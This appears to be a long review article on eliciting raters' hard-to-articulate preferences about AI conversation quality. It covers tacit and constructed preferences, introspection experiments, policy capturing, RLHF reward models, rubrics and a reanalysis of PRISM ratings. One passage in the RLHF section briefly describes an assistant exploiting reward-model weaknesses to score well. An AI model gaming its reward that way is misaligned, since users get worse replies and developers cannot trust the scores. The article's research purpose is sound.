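# Eliciting preferences people cannot articulate about the quality of AI conversation

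## What it means to have a preference one cannot put into words

Conversational quality is how good an AI assistant's replies are in open-ended talk, judged by their tone, timing, tact, relevance, length and interest. People can often tell which of two replies is better without being able to say why, and they sometimes contradict themselves when asked again. Developers still depend on these judgments to train assistants and to check whether a new version talks better than the old one.

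Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Today was awful. I froze in the middle of my presentation." The assistant drafts two replies. One says "I'm sorry to hear that" and then lists five ways to recover from a bad presentation. The other is "Oh no, in front of everyone. What happened?" The developer shows both to a rater, a person who scores or compares an assistant's replies (many sources say "annotator"). The rater picks the short one and, when asked why, can only say that it feels better.

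The two replies can't be checked against a correct answer, as they could be if the user had asked for 17 times 23. Both are polite and on topic, and another user with the same bad day might want the list. According to *GrowLoop* (2026), a paper on evaluating conversation, when two listeners disagree about whether a reply sounds natural, neither is wrong. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of training methods, that it is hard to specify tone, politeness and creativity through one correct response for a model to copy. They add that people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write the ideal one.

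Developers therefore have to use people's choices to decide which answers count as correct. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes having five raters label each pair of replies, then taking the mean of the three who agreed most as the true label. This produces a usable label but discards the other two judgments, and a rater who disagrees with the others about a conversation isn't necessarily wrong.

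### Three meanings of "cannot articulate"

The rater in the example may have a tacit preference, which is stable and shows in choices but which the person cannot fully express. Such a rater might have liked short, curious replies to bad news for years and would pick one again next month. The rater may instead have had no view about such replies until two appeared side by side, and then formed one from whatever stood out, such as the size of the five-item list. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, and wording, order and context shape it. Or the rater may have had no preference and clicked only because the form required an answer, which survey researchers call a non-attitude.

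A single click looks the same whether it reflects a tacit preference, a constructed preference or a non-attitude, but the developer should handle each differently. A tacit preference is good data without an explanation, so the developer should collect more choices and work out from them what the rater responds to. If the preference is constructed, the developer should improve how the question is presented, including what the rater sees, in what order, and with how much time and context. A non-attitude contains no preference to recover, so collecting more such answers only adds noise, and the developer should leave them out or give them little weight.

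Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish weak preferences, non-attitudes and measurement artifacts in the data on which developers train assistants. In their view, a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which developers can measure and may defensibly train on. A non-attitude also produces varying answers, but there is no preference behind them, and standard statistical models of choice do not distinguish it from a weak preference. A measurement artifact arises when the rater misreads the task or the interface distorts the answer, so the developer has to fix the instrument or screen the raters. Raters may also interpret the same word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the question will not expose this difference, because each rater answers consistently.

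The idea of a non-attitude comes from political surveys. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side twice in a row, when ten would have done so by chance. Converse proposed that some people had firm opinions that never changed, while the rest answered at random. This model fitted one question almost perfectly, on whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power, and the others less closely. People who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much more consistent answers about it.

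*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) reexamined the panel study of 1956 to 1960 and rejected the thesis that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans held true attitudes, partly because a person can hold an attitude and still answer somewhat differently at different times. Likewise, a rater's inconsistency is evidence of a missing preference but not proof. Ghafouri and colleagues expect less inconsistency when raters compare two concrete replies than when people answer abstract questions, at least when one reply is clearly better. They still find that raters waver often enough for the distinction between inconsistent answers and missing preferences to matter.

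### Where the concepts come from

The philosopher Michael Polanyi began a later book, *The Tacit Dimension*, from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", as *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes it. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) describes a case much like the rater's, in which people recognise the mood in a face but can name the signs only vaguely. He explains that they attend to the whole and rely on the parts. If they turn their attention to the parts, they grasp the whole less well, just as someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to its sound loses its meaning. He also cites experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. Polanyi thought that taking a thing apart and putting it back together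 deepens one's understanding of it. But he held that definitions ultimately rest on pointing at instances, and that the learner has to bridge the remaining gap alone. On this account, a developer who wants to convey what a good reply is will need examples as well as instructions.

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it is, and classifies it by what prevents people from explaining it. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like balancing on a bicycle. A formula relates the rider's speed and angle of imbalance to the curve the rider must take, and a robot might use it to steer even though no person can. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Kiesling, in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, reports Collins's example of cycling in traffic, which requires knowing unspoken conventions that vary hugely between places and periods. Collins, in *Analysing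 Tacit Knowledge*, holds that people can in principle spell out somatic knowledge but cannot spell out collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". Relational tacit knowledge, his third category, covers things that go unsaid for no deep reason, such as when nobody realised the listener needed to hear them.

Reading two short messages takes little physical skill, so the rater's difficulty is probably relational or collective, or both, since Collins finds that the kinds usually occur together. The relational part might include the view that a list of tips looks cold in reply to bad news, which the rater might readily express if someone asked about lists. The collective part would include how soon a friend may turn from sympathy to advice, a convention that differs between offices and families. If Collins is right, better questions will bring out the remark about lists, but a written guide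 to the conventions will always be somewhat incomplete.

Not all of this is necessarily knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* criticises Collins for describing tasks when he means to describe what people know, and takes an example from Collins's research on lasers. Scientists who copied a working design used a short electrical lead, and their laser worked, but they did not necessarily know that the lead mattered. Similarly, a model could match raters' choices by relying on a feature of the replies that no rater cares about. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) find that models trained directly on human judgments predict them better than written criteria and programmed checks do. They call the difference a gap, without claiming that it consists of tacit knowledge.

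Polanyi and Collins both assume that people already have the knowledge they cannot put into words. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews two decades of experiments by psychologists and economists which suggest that preferences are often "constructed—not merely revealed" when someone asks for them. In one study, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered players a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and another with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips. Players chose the two about equally often. Yet of those who chose the safer bet, 87% then asked a higher price for selling the riskier one, probably because naming a price draws attention to the amount one could win. Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect but succeeded only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic limits the claim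 to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so judgments of a chatbot's replies may not all be constructed. Where preferences are constructed, he favours constructing them with care. He quotes earlier work with Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory, in which survey designers act as "architects" who build a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists who uncover one.

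### How judgments become behaviour

The usual way to turn judgments into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the standard sequence, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the developer starts with a language model trained to predict the next word in a large body of text, and trains it further on example replies written by people. The model then produces several replies to the same prompt, and raters say which of two they prefer. The developer uses many of these pairwise comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. The reward model is often itself a language model whose last layer, which predicts words, has been replaced by one that outputs a single number.

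The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of two replies, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

If reply A scores 1 point higher than reply B, the reward model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, and a score shows how a reply compares with other replies to the same prompt but not whether it is any good. The model also assumes that each reply has one underlying score, which is wrong when preferences are circular or when groups of raters want different things. Random clicks from a rater with no preference look exactly like a close contest between two equally good replies.

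In the last step, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model is imperfect, and an assistant under strong pressure to score well can exploit its weaknesses. If the reward model has learned from the bad-day comparison that short replies win, but has missed that the short reply also asked a question, the assistant may become curt. To limit this problem, the developer subtracts a penalty from the score when the assistant drifts far from the model it started as. Developers usually repeat the sequence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a continuing process in which they keep updating the comparisons, the test prompts and the reward model. Beam's developers, for example, regularly collect new comparisons and separate ratings of attributes such as clarity, tone and focus.

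Another approach is to write the criteria down in a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a reply. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and recommends making the criteria independent, so that a judge can check each one separately. The judge is now often an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares replies in place of a person. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), the LLM judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets. Developers can use that score to train an assistant, just as they use the score from a reward model.

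A rubric for the bad-day message might give 0.5 for acknowledging the feeling, 0.3 for inviting the user to say more and 0.2 for staying under forty words. The list of tips earns 0.5 and the short reply earns 1.0, which agrees with the rater. But "Your distress is noted. Please elaborate." also earns 1.0, and hardly anyone would want to receive it. Polanyi's account would predict this, since the rubric scores separately what the rater takes in as a whole. Rubrics still have the advantage that people can read, debate and correct them, and *GrowLoop* argues that a reward is hard to trust if nobody can interpret or debug its criteria. LLM judges are also far cheaper than people at scale, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that their preferences may pass on the judge's biases.

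To improve an assistant using such judgments, researchers first need to find out how well people explain their choices and whether people reward what they ask for. They then need to check that the choices are stable, decide how to ask for them, and fit a model to the answers. Next, they need to infer the criteria behind the choices and write down those that can be put into words. Finally, they need to train the assistant and test whether its conversations have improved.

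## How well people can explain their own judgments

The easiest way to learn why a rater prefers a reply is to ask. Psychologists have tested such explanations since the 1970s, mostly for choices between goods, pictures and treatments rather than chatbot replies. In a typical test, the researcher changes one feature of the situation, checks whether this affects people's choices, and compares the result with the reasons they give.

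### Explanations that miss the cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

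People also name causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out changed the average rating of the story's emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. The other students, who saw the description only afterwards, predicted almost exactly the effects that the first group reported.

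Nisbett and Wilson's explanation for this match is that people judge what would plausibly lead someone to choose as they did and report that, rather than recalling the mental process behind their choice. People expect a description of squalor to make a tragedy sadder, but they don't expect stockings to be better because of their place on a table. They can therefore explain a choice fluently and be wrong. The Psychologist reports that when researchers secretly swapped jars of jam and tea, people could be as confident as usual in a choice they had never made. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, people will be right when the real cause is easy to notice and is something they expect to matter. A rater who says the short reply to the bad-day message felt warmer may be correct, but might say the same if the real cause of the preference was that the short reply appeared second.

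People can also get cause and effect backwards when they explain their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him answer warmly and half coldly, but his appearance, mannerisms and accent stayed essentially the same. Most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those who saw the cold version denied that disliking the teacher had affected their view of his accent, and said the accent had made them dislike him. Similarly, when a developer asks raters to score a reply's tone and clarity separately, a rater who dislikes the reply overall may mark down its tone and then cite the tone as the reason for disliking it.

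These experiments do not show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. They add that their own guesses about which features would matter were no better than the participants' reports. In one of their studies, most students who watched a film through a badly focused projector correctly said that the focus had not affected their ratings.

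Newell and Shanks also raise a more basic objection to the stockings study in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a critical review from 2014. They point out that people usually inspect a row of goods one at a time from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the newer pair unless it is worse. If the stockings are identical, the shopper will always choose the rightmost pair. The shopper is then correct to say that the choice was about quality, since position only determined the order of inspection. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and picks the last one. It would be odd to say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced the choice. A fair test would have asked shoppers whether they compared the pairs in sequence. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, similarly argues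 that sceptical readings of the study are mistaken about what introspection should be able to reveal.

The objection weakens the study as evidence about the unconscious, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know what would change a rater's choice. A shopper can truthfully answer "quality" without revealing that rearranging the table would change the winner. Newell and Shanks have a stronger case against the further claim that people explain themselves no better than an onlooker could. They cite several later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did, so a rater's explanation can contain information that a developer could not have guessed.

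### Judgments that change when people give reasons

Asking people for reasons may change their preferences, as well as produce wrong explanations. Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The students tasted five jams, and half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating it, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The students who only rated the jams came close to the experts' ratings. Those who wrote reasons agreed with the experts much less, according to JoVE's teaching guide to the experiment, *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*.

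In a second study, Wilson and Schooler looked at 243 students' preferences among college courses. Some students analysed their reasons first, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons can draw attention to criteria that are poor guides, whereas rating many attributes can make the options look more alike. Two AI replies could also look more alike to a rater who has to score them on a dozen qualities before choosing between them.

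However, agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for taste. A student who likes a jam that experts dislike has not obviously made a mistake. For the courses, the "expert opinion" was other students' evaluations. Wilson raised this doubt himself, and he and new colleagues ran an experiment in which they judged each choice by whether the person was still happy with it later.

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, after being told that they would not have to hand in their answers. The rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then rated the posters and, while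 the experimenter was out of the room, chose one to take home as a surprise gift.

Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. An experimenter who did not know each student's group phoned them an average of about 25 days later and reached 40. The experimenter asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. On a scale combining these answers, with an average of about zero, the students who had given reasons scored -0.26 and the others scored 0.26. The two groups had liked their posters about equally when they chose them, so the difference in satisfaction developed later.

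In Wilson and colleagues' explanation of the result, a student sees the Monet and likes it without knowing exactly which features she is responding to. When she has to give her reasons on the questionnaire, she writes down ones that come to mind easily and sound sensible, perhaps that the colours are a little dull and that the cat is funny. If these reasons happen to favour the cat, her opinion shifts towards that poster and she takes it home. Once she stops analysing it there, the reasons fade, she goes back to her usual way of looking at pictures, and she likes the poster less.

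The students' own notes support the early steps. On average they wrote 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although students in the other group hardly ever wanted one. For the paintings, the numbers were 1.59 and 1.20. The opinion implied by a student's reasons also correlated closely with her later ratings (0.93 on average). The last step has weaker support. Only six of the students who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster could be reached for the follow-up, so Wilson and colleagues could not firmly show that the students who had switched were the ones who regretted their choice.

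In the bad-day example, raters can easily explain that the five-item list is practical and thorough. It is harder to explain why the short reply, "What happened?", is well timed. If the form requires a written justification before the choice, a rater who at first liked the short reply could end up choosing the list. Asking for the choice first at least records the preference before the explanation can alter it.

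Giving reasons may also make people less consistent. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, had 32 students rate the attractiveness of Chinese characters twice, about 50 minutes apart. They told half the students that careful reasoning gives more accurate judgments, and told the other half the same about first impressions. On a 50-point scale, ratings changed by an average of 7.9 points among those who reasoned and 5.8 among those who did not. A study of 73 students looking at paintings gave a similar result. In a third study, 60 students tasted jellybeans. Those given no instructions on how to judge them were about as consistent as those who followed their first impressions, which suggests that reasoning reduced consistency rather than that first impressions increased it.

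All of these experiments on preferences are small except the one on courses. The p-values in Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's first three studies ran from 0.028 to 0.05, close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. These results also don't imply that people decide best without thinking. Dijksterhuis and other colleagues had claimed that people make better complex decisions after a distraction, reporting that 60% picked the best of several cars after distraction, compared with 25% after deliberating. Newell and Shanks reply that very few experiments have shown distraction to beat both careful thought and an immediate decision. If distraction beats careful thought but not an immediate decision, the conditions for careful thought may have been poor.

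### Verbal overshadowing

Verbal overshadowing occurs when describing something one has seen makes it harder to recognise afterwards. In experiments that Schooler and Engstler-Schooler published in 1990, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were 22 to 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated writing task instead.

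Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated this work in 31 laboratories, which committed to their methods before collecting data. Participants watched the 44-second video, spent five minutes describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, worked on a crossword for 20 minutes, and then looked at eight faces. Describing the robber lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). The organisers had meant to put the crossword before the description, and noticed the mistake before analysing any results. Twenty-two of the laboratories ran the study again in the intended order, so that people described the robber just before seeing the line-up. The description now lowered correct identifications by 16 points (12.1 to 20.5), and did so in every laboratory.

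Verbal overshadowing is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on timing. Its cause is less clear because the robber was always in the line-up. Describing him might have damaged people's memory or only made them more reluctant to pick anyone.

The replication does not confirm the jam and poster results, because participants in a line-up have to find a correct answer from memory. The poster students could see the posters while they wrote, and their liking for the posters changed. The poster study is therefore closer to the situation of a rater with both replies on the screen. Verbal overshadowing would be more relevant if a developer asked users to describe a conversation and later to recognise which version they had seen.

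### Recovering the weights behind a judgment

The experiments so far tested one influence at a time, but most judgments depend on several. Psychologists often describe these judgments with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. For example, a doctor cannot observe a disease directly and infers it from cues, which are observable properties such as blood pressure and age. The cues stand between the disease and the diagnosis as a lens stands between an object and the eye. The model separates how well each cue predicts the disease from how heavily the doctor relies on it. A doctor might know which cues predict the disease and still be wrong about which ones they rely on.

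Policy capturing measures how much a person relies on each cue when judging. The researcher collects the person's judgments of many cases, records the cues in each case, and uses regression to estimate the weight of each cue. The researcher also asks the person for the weights directly, for example by having them divide 100 points among the cues, and compares the two sets of weights.

Suppose a rater says that a good reply to bad news should ask a question and be short, and gives these cues 70 and 30 points. The developer then collects the rater's choices between many pairs of replies. The rater picks a reply that asks a question over an equally long one that doesn't 62% of the time, and picks a short reply over a longer but otherwise similar one 82% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to score differences of about 0.5 and 1.5.

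| Cue | Stated points | How often the rater picks the reply that has it | Recovered weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | 70 | 62% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Is short | 30 | 82% | 1.5 | 75% |

The difference matters when the cues conflict, as when a rater compares a short reply with no question to a long reply with one. The recovered weights give the short reply an advantage of 1.5 - 0.5 = 1 point, so the rater should pick it about 73% of the time. Dividing the same total weight of 2 according to the stated points gives 1.4 for the question and 0.6 for brevity. This puts the short reply 0.8 points behind, so the rater should pick it 31% of the time. A developer who relied on the stated weights would build an assistant that gives long replies with questions, but this rater would usually prefer shorter replies.

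Researchers have found similar gaps in real judgments. Slovic and Lichtenstein noted in 1971 that judges tend to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate their reliance on major ones. In a 1972 study of 13 professional stockbrokers by Slovic and colleagues, the weights the brokers stated had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights recovered from their judgments. Each of the eight cues was the most important one according to at least one broker. Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis reviews lens model research more broadly.

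People do better when they only have to recognise their own weights. In studies from 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty asked participants to find their own weight profile in an array, and reported an "astonishing degree of insight". However, the participants' stated weights matched the weights recovered from their judgments no better than in earlier research, and the recovered weights predicted new judgments better in almost every case. Participants could evidently recognise something about their judgments that they could not put into numbers.

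Harries and colleagues tested the same thing with family doctors in 2000. The doctors had decided whether to prescribe drugs such as cholesterol-lowering medicines for 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 cues. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of recovered weights, one of them the doctor's own, and chose the three that seemed closest. The doctor's own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. This suggests that we may learn more from raters by asking them which of several summaries fits their choices than by asking them for a description from scratch.

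Newell and Shanks, who review these studies, think that poor methods account for much of the apparent lack of insight. They hold that researchers testing awareness should ask about information the person used, ask as soon as possible, provide the same prompts that were present during the judgment, and avoid pressures such as the wish to look good. Asking people to estimate their weights once, after hundreds of judgments, meets few of these conditions. People may also take "important" to mean important for the disease rather than for their own diagnoses.

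The regression can also mislead. In real patients, being overweight and having high blood pressure tend to go together, so a doctor may use either sign to reach the same decision. Researchers often construct artificial patients in whom the two are unrelated. A doctor who switches between the signs will then seem to rely only moderately on each, even though "both are very important" was an honest answer. Reilly and Doherty found a closer match between stated and recovered weights when they kept the natural links between cues. People may also compare a case with one they remember, or check only one cue, instead of adding up cues. A list of weights cannot represent either method.

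People explain their judgments better when they are asked better questions. In 2006, Lagnado and colleagues had people learn to make predictions from several cues and asked them on every trial how much they had relied on each cue. These ratings correlated strongly with the weights recovered from their predictions, and asking for the ratings did not make the predictions less accurate. In 2000, Ikomi and Guion used structured interviews to ask 19 flight instructors how they made their judgments. For 12 of them, the policies they described predicted their judgments better than the weights the researchers had recovered did.

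### When explanations can be trusted

According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson admitted in 2002 that the claims of 1977 had been too far-reaching. The original paper already allowed that people have access to mental contents such as feelings, even if the processes behind them stay hidden. On that view, raters are usually reliable about which reply they like and less reliable about why. *Reflections on Conscious Reflection* (Halberstadt and Wilson, 2008) argues that people are right to trust their intuitions in some circumstances but not in others.

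Researchers still disagree about how much of decision-making is unconscious. Newell and Shanks concluded in 2014 that there was little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in the areas they reviewed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that weak measures of awareness limit the evidence, but argue that Newell and Shanks understate what remains. In a 2023 book, reviewed in Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Newell and Shanks add that much of the evidence has failed to replicate. A developer doesn't need to settle this question, because a rater might be fully conscious of the thoughts behind a choice and still describe them badly when filling in a form an hour later about how much each factor mattered.

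Explanations are most likely to be accurate when few things could plausibly have caused the judgment. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener. People have few reasons to like one, and the reasons they think of are probably the real ones. The nearest equivalent in conversation may be a reply that gets the user's name wrong. The rater knows what is wrong, and a developer can safely trust the explanation. Judgments also seem to stay more consistent when the information is simple. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis found in two further experiments that the harm from deliberation depended on how complex the information was.

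Giving reasons probably changes people's preferences less when they know the subject well. In the poster study, it reduced later satisfaction mainly among students who had taken few art courses. Their average score was -0.54, against 0.21 for similar students who had not given reasons. Among students who had taken more courses, the scores were -0.02 and 0.14. With so few students, the difference between the two levels of knowledge was not statistically significant by the standard test, but an earlier experiment by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn found the same pattern for political opinions. They suggest that knowledgeable people hold more consistent beliefs, so whichever reasons come to mind tend to support their original opinion. An experienced counsellor might therefore be able to explain a preference between two replies to bad news without changing it, while a novice might not.

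What the question asks for also matters. According to Wilson and colleagues, people who focus on how they feel about something, without trying to explain the feeling, do not change their attitudes the way people who analyse their reasons do. A rater can therefore report that a reply felt cold, or point to the sentence where it began to feel that way, with less risk of changing their judgment than if they tried to explain why.

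Halberstadt and Wilson note that irrelevant information and automatic prejudice can contaminate intuitions, so an undisturbed first reaction is not always the one to keep. If a rater marks down a reply because it is written in a dialect they look down on, having to justify the score might lead them to reconsider it.

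## Comparing what people say they want from an assistant with what they reward

Most of the laboratory work on self-insight concerned things like jams, posters and patients. Making the same comparison for AI replies requires people who say what they want from an assistant and also rate its replies. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected both stated preferences and ratings from 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They matched the UK and US samples to census figures, but the participants as a whole were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

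Participants first filled in a survey, using sliders to rate how important it was that an AI language model, for example, "produces factual and informative responses". Almost everyone wanted factual, well-written and helpful replies, and these attributes averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Opinions differed much more on whether replies should reflect the user's own values, an attribute that averaged 54.

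The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations, two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. The conversation continued with the model that had scored highest. Afterwards, participants rated its first reply on the attributes from the survey ("This response was well-written"), rated how much each attribute had mattered ("I chose this response because it was well-written"), and commented in their own words. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidance on what makes a reply good. They told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to stop length from affecting the ratings.

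Kirk and colleagues found that the survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons people gave later. Longer replies and replies with lists scored higher, and refusals scored lower, but these and a few similar features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

### What earned higher ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They used the opening round of each conversation, which gave them 29,347 replies from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people.

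Comparing long and short replies across the whole dataset could mislead, because generous raters might happen to ask questions that need long answers. Chen and colleagues therefore compared replies only with other replies to the same prompt, which the same person had rated. Their regression has the form

rating = conversation baseline + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

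The baseline accounts for everything that the replies in one conversation have in common, such as the rater's generosity and the difficulty of the prompt. If a generous rater gives three replies 70, 80 and 90, and a strict rater gives three replies to another prompt 20, 30 and 40, subtracting each conversation's average removes these differences and turns both sets into -10, 0 and 10. The model effect accounts for the possibility that the best models also write the longest replies, and the position effect accounts for where each reply appeared on the screen.

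Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each reply by computer. They designed seven as proxies for the attributes in the survey and added five that the survey had not covered. Each weight in the table is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature, holding the other features constant.

| Feature of the reply | Survey attribute it stands for | Weight |
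|---|---|---|
| Length | None | 5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| Freedom from cut-off or repeated text | Fluency | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the rater's self-description | Values | 0.83 |
| Phrases such as "on the other hand" | Diversity of viewpoints | 0.65 |
| Positive sentiment | None | 0.19 |
| Phrases such as "great question" | None | 0.09 |
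| Phrases that urge caution | Safety | 0.05 |
| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | -0.07 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | -0.51 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | -2.14 |

Length had the largest weight even though Kirk and colleagues had tried to neutralise it. The median reply had only 57 words, so this doesn't mean that people want essays. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters preferred longer replies only until repetition became a problem. Longer replies may also say more, and the regression cannot separate the effect of extra words from that of extra content.

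The weights also depended on the type of conversation. Length raised scores by 1.68 points more when the topic was controversial than when participants could talk about anything, and refusals lowered them by 1.18 points less.

These features leave out most of what makes one reply better than another. Which model wrote each reply and where it appeared explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. Inconsistency and qualities such as tact and timing could account for some of the rest.

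### Stated priorities and perceived qualities

If people's stated priorities guide their ratings, someone who puts safety first should reward safe replies more than other people do. To test this, Chen and colleagues let each weight vary from person to person:

weight = average weight + g × stated priority

A person's stated priority for an attribute is how many standard deviations their answer is above or below the average of their seven answers. This corrects for people who push nearly every slider to the top. If g is zero, a person's survey answers don't help predict what they reward.

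Across the seven attributes, g averaged 0.09 rating points (95% confidence interval -0.08 to 0.25), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence for a link was clearest for helpfulness. People who called it more important gave more weight to replies that stayed close to the prompt, but this result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests only when Chen and colleagues used the original slider scores.

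When people seem not to know what they want, the computer measures may be at fault. Suppose the rater in the bad-day example says that empathy is important, and a developer measures empathy by counting phrases such as "I'm sorry". The rater then picks "Oh no, in front of everyone. What happened?", which contains no such phrase. The rater appears to ignore their own priority because the developer's count doesn't measure what the rater means by empathy.

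PRISM shows signs of the same problem. How safe participants thought a reply was had practically no relation to the number of cautionary phrases in it, and how factual it seemed had practically no relation to the number of figures and capitalised words. But longer replies seemed more factual, and replies with lists seemed more helpful. In lens model terms, people were inferring the attributes from cues that the survey had not mentioned.

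Chen and colleagues therefore tried a measure based on what people perceived. They split the participants at random, used one half's ratings to work out how factual, safe or creative each model seemed, and tested whether people in the other half preferred models that seemed strong on the attributes they gave priority. They did, with an average g of 0.93 when this measure was estimated on its own. An intermediate measure, which combined the twelve text features to predict people's perceptions, gave 0.42.

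Chen and colleagues tested whether people with strong priorities simply prefer good models by mismatching the attributes, for instance by pairing the priority a person gave to one attribute with how strong the models seemed on another. The average g fell to -0.06, so the match is specific to the attribute. The effect is still modest, at 0.93 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 5.56 points for length.

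### Requests and reasons

People revealed more about length when they raised it themselves. In the written comments, Chen and colleagues found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for shorter replies and 24% for longer ones. Those who asked for shorter replies in their other conversations gave length less weight. Someone who did so in all their other conversations would have an estimated length weight 6.16 points lower than someone who never mentioned length, enough to cancel the average preference for longer replies. The link remained when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. Adding the relative priorities from the survey did not detectably improve the prediction.

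An independent coder read a sample of comments and found that about three quarters of the requests flagged by the strict search rules were genuine. But the rules had missed around four in five of the requests in the full set, including many indirect ones, such as a wish for more examples. The true share of people who asked for a different length is therefore probably higher.

The reasons people gave for a choice matched their impressions of the reply much more closely than they matched its text. People who said they chose a reply because it was factual usually also rated it as factual, with a standardised association of 0.55. The association between a reason and the text feature used as a proxy for it was only 0.03. Developers can therefore use the reasons to learn how a reply came across, but they can learn little about which words or formatting created that impression. Even the link with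 impressions may be inflated, because participants rated the reply and their reasons at the same time. They might have liked the reply first and then rated its qualities higher to match, as the students who disliked a teacher went on to dislike his accent.

Earlier researchers had taken such explanations as a sign of what influences raters. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked paid raters to compare two replies and justify each choice in writing, then used a language model to classify 6,618 of the justifications. The model classified 90.1% as discussing matters such as relevance, accuracy or clear writing, 5.9% as discussing style, 1.4% as discussing how far a reply matched or agreed with the user, and 0.5% as mentioning empathy. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that their instructions had kept raters focused on substance.

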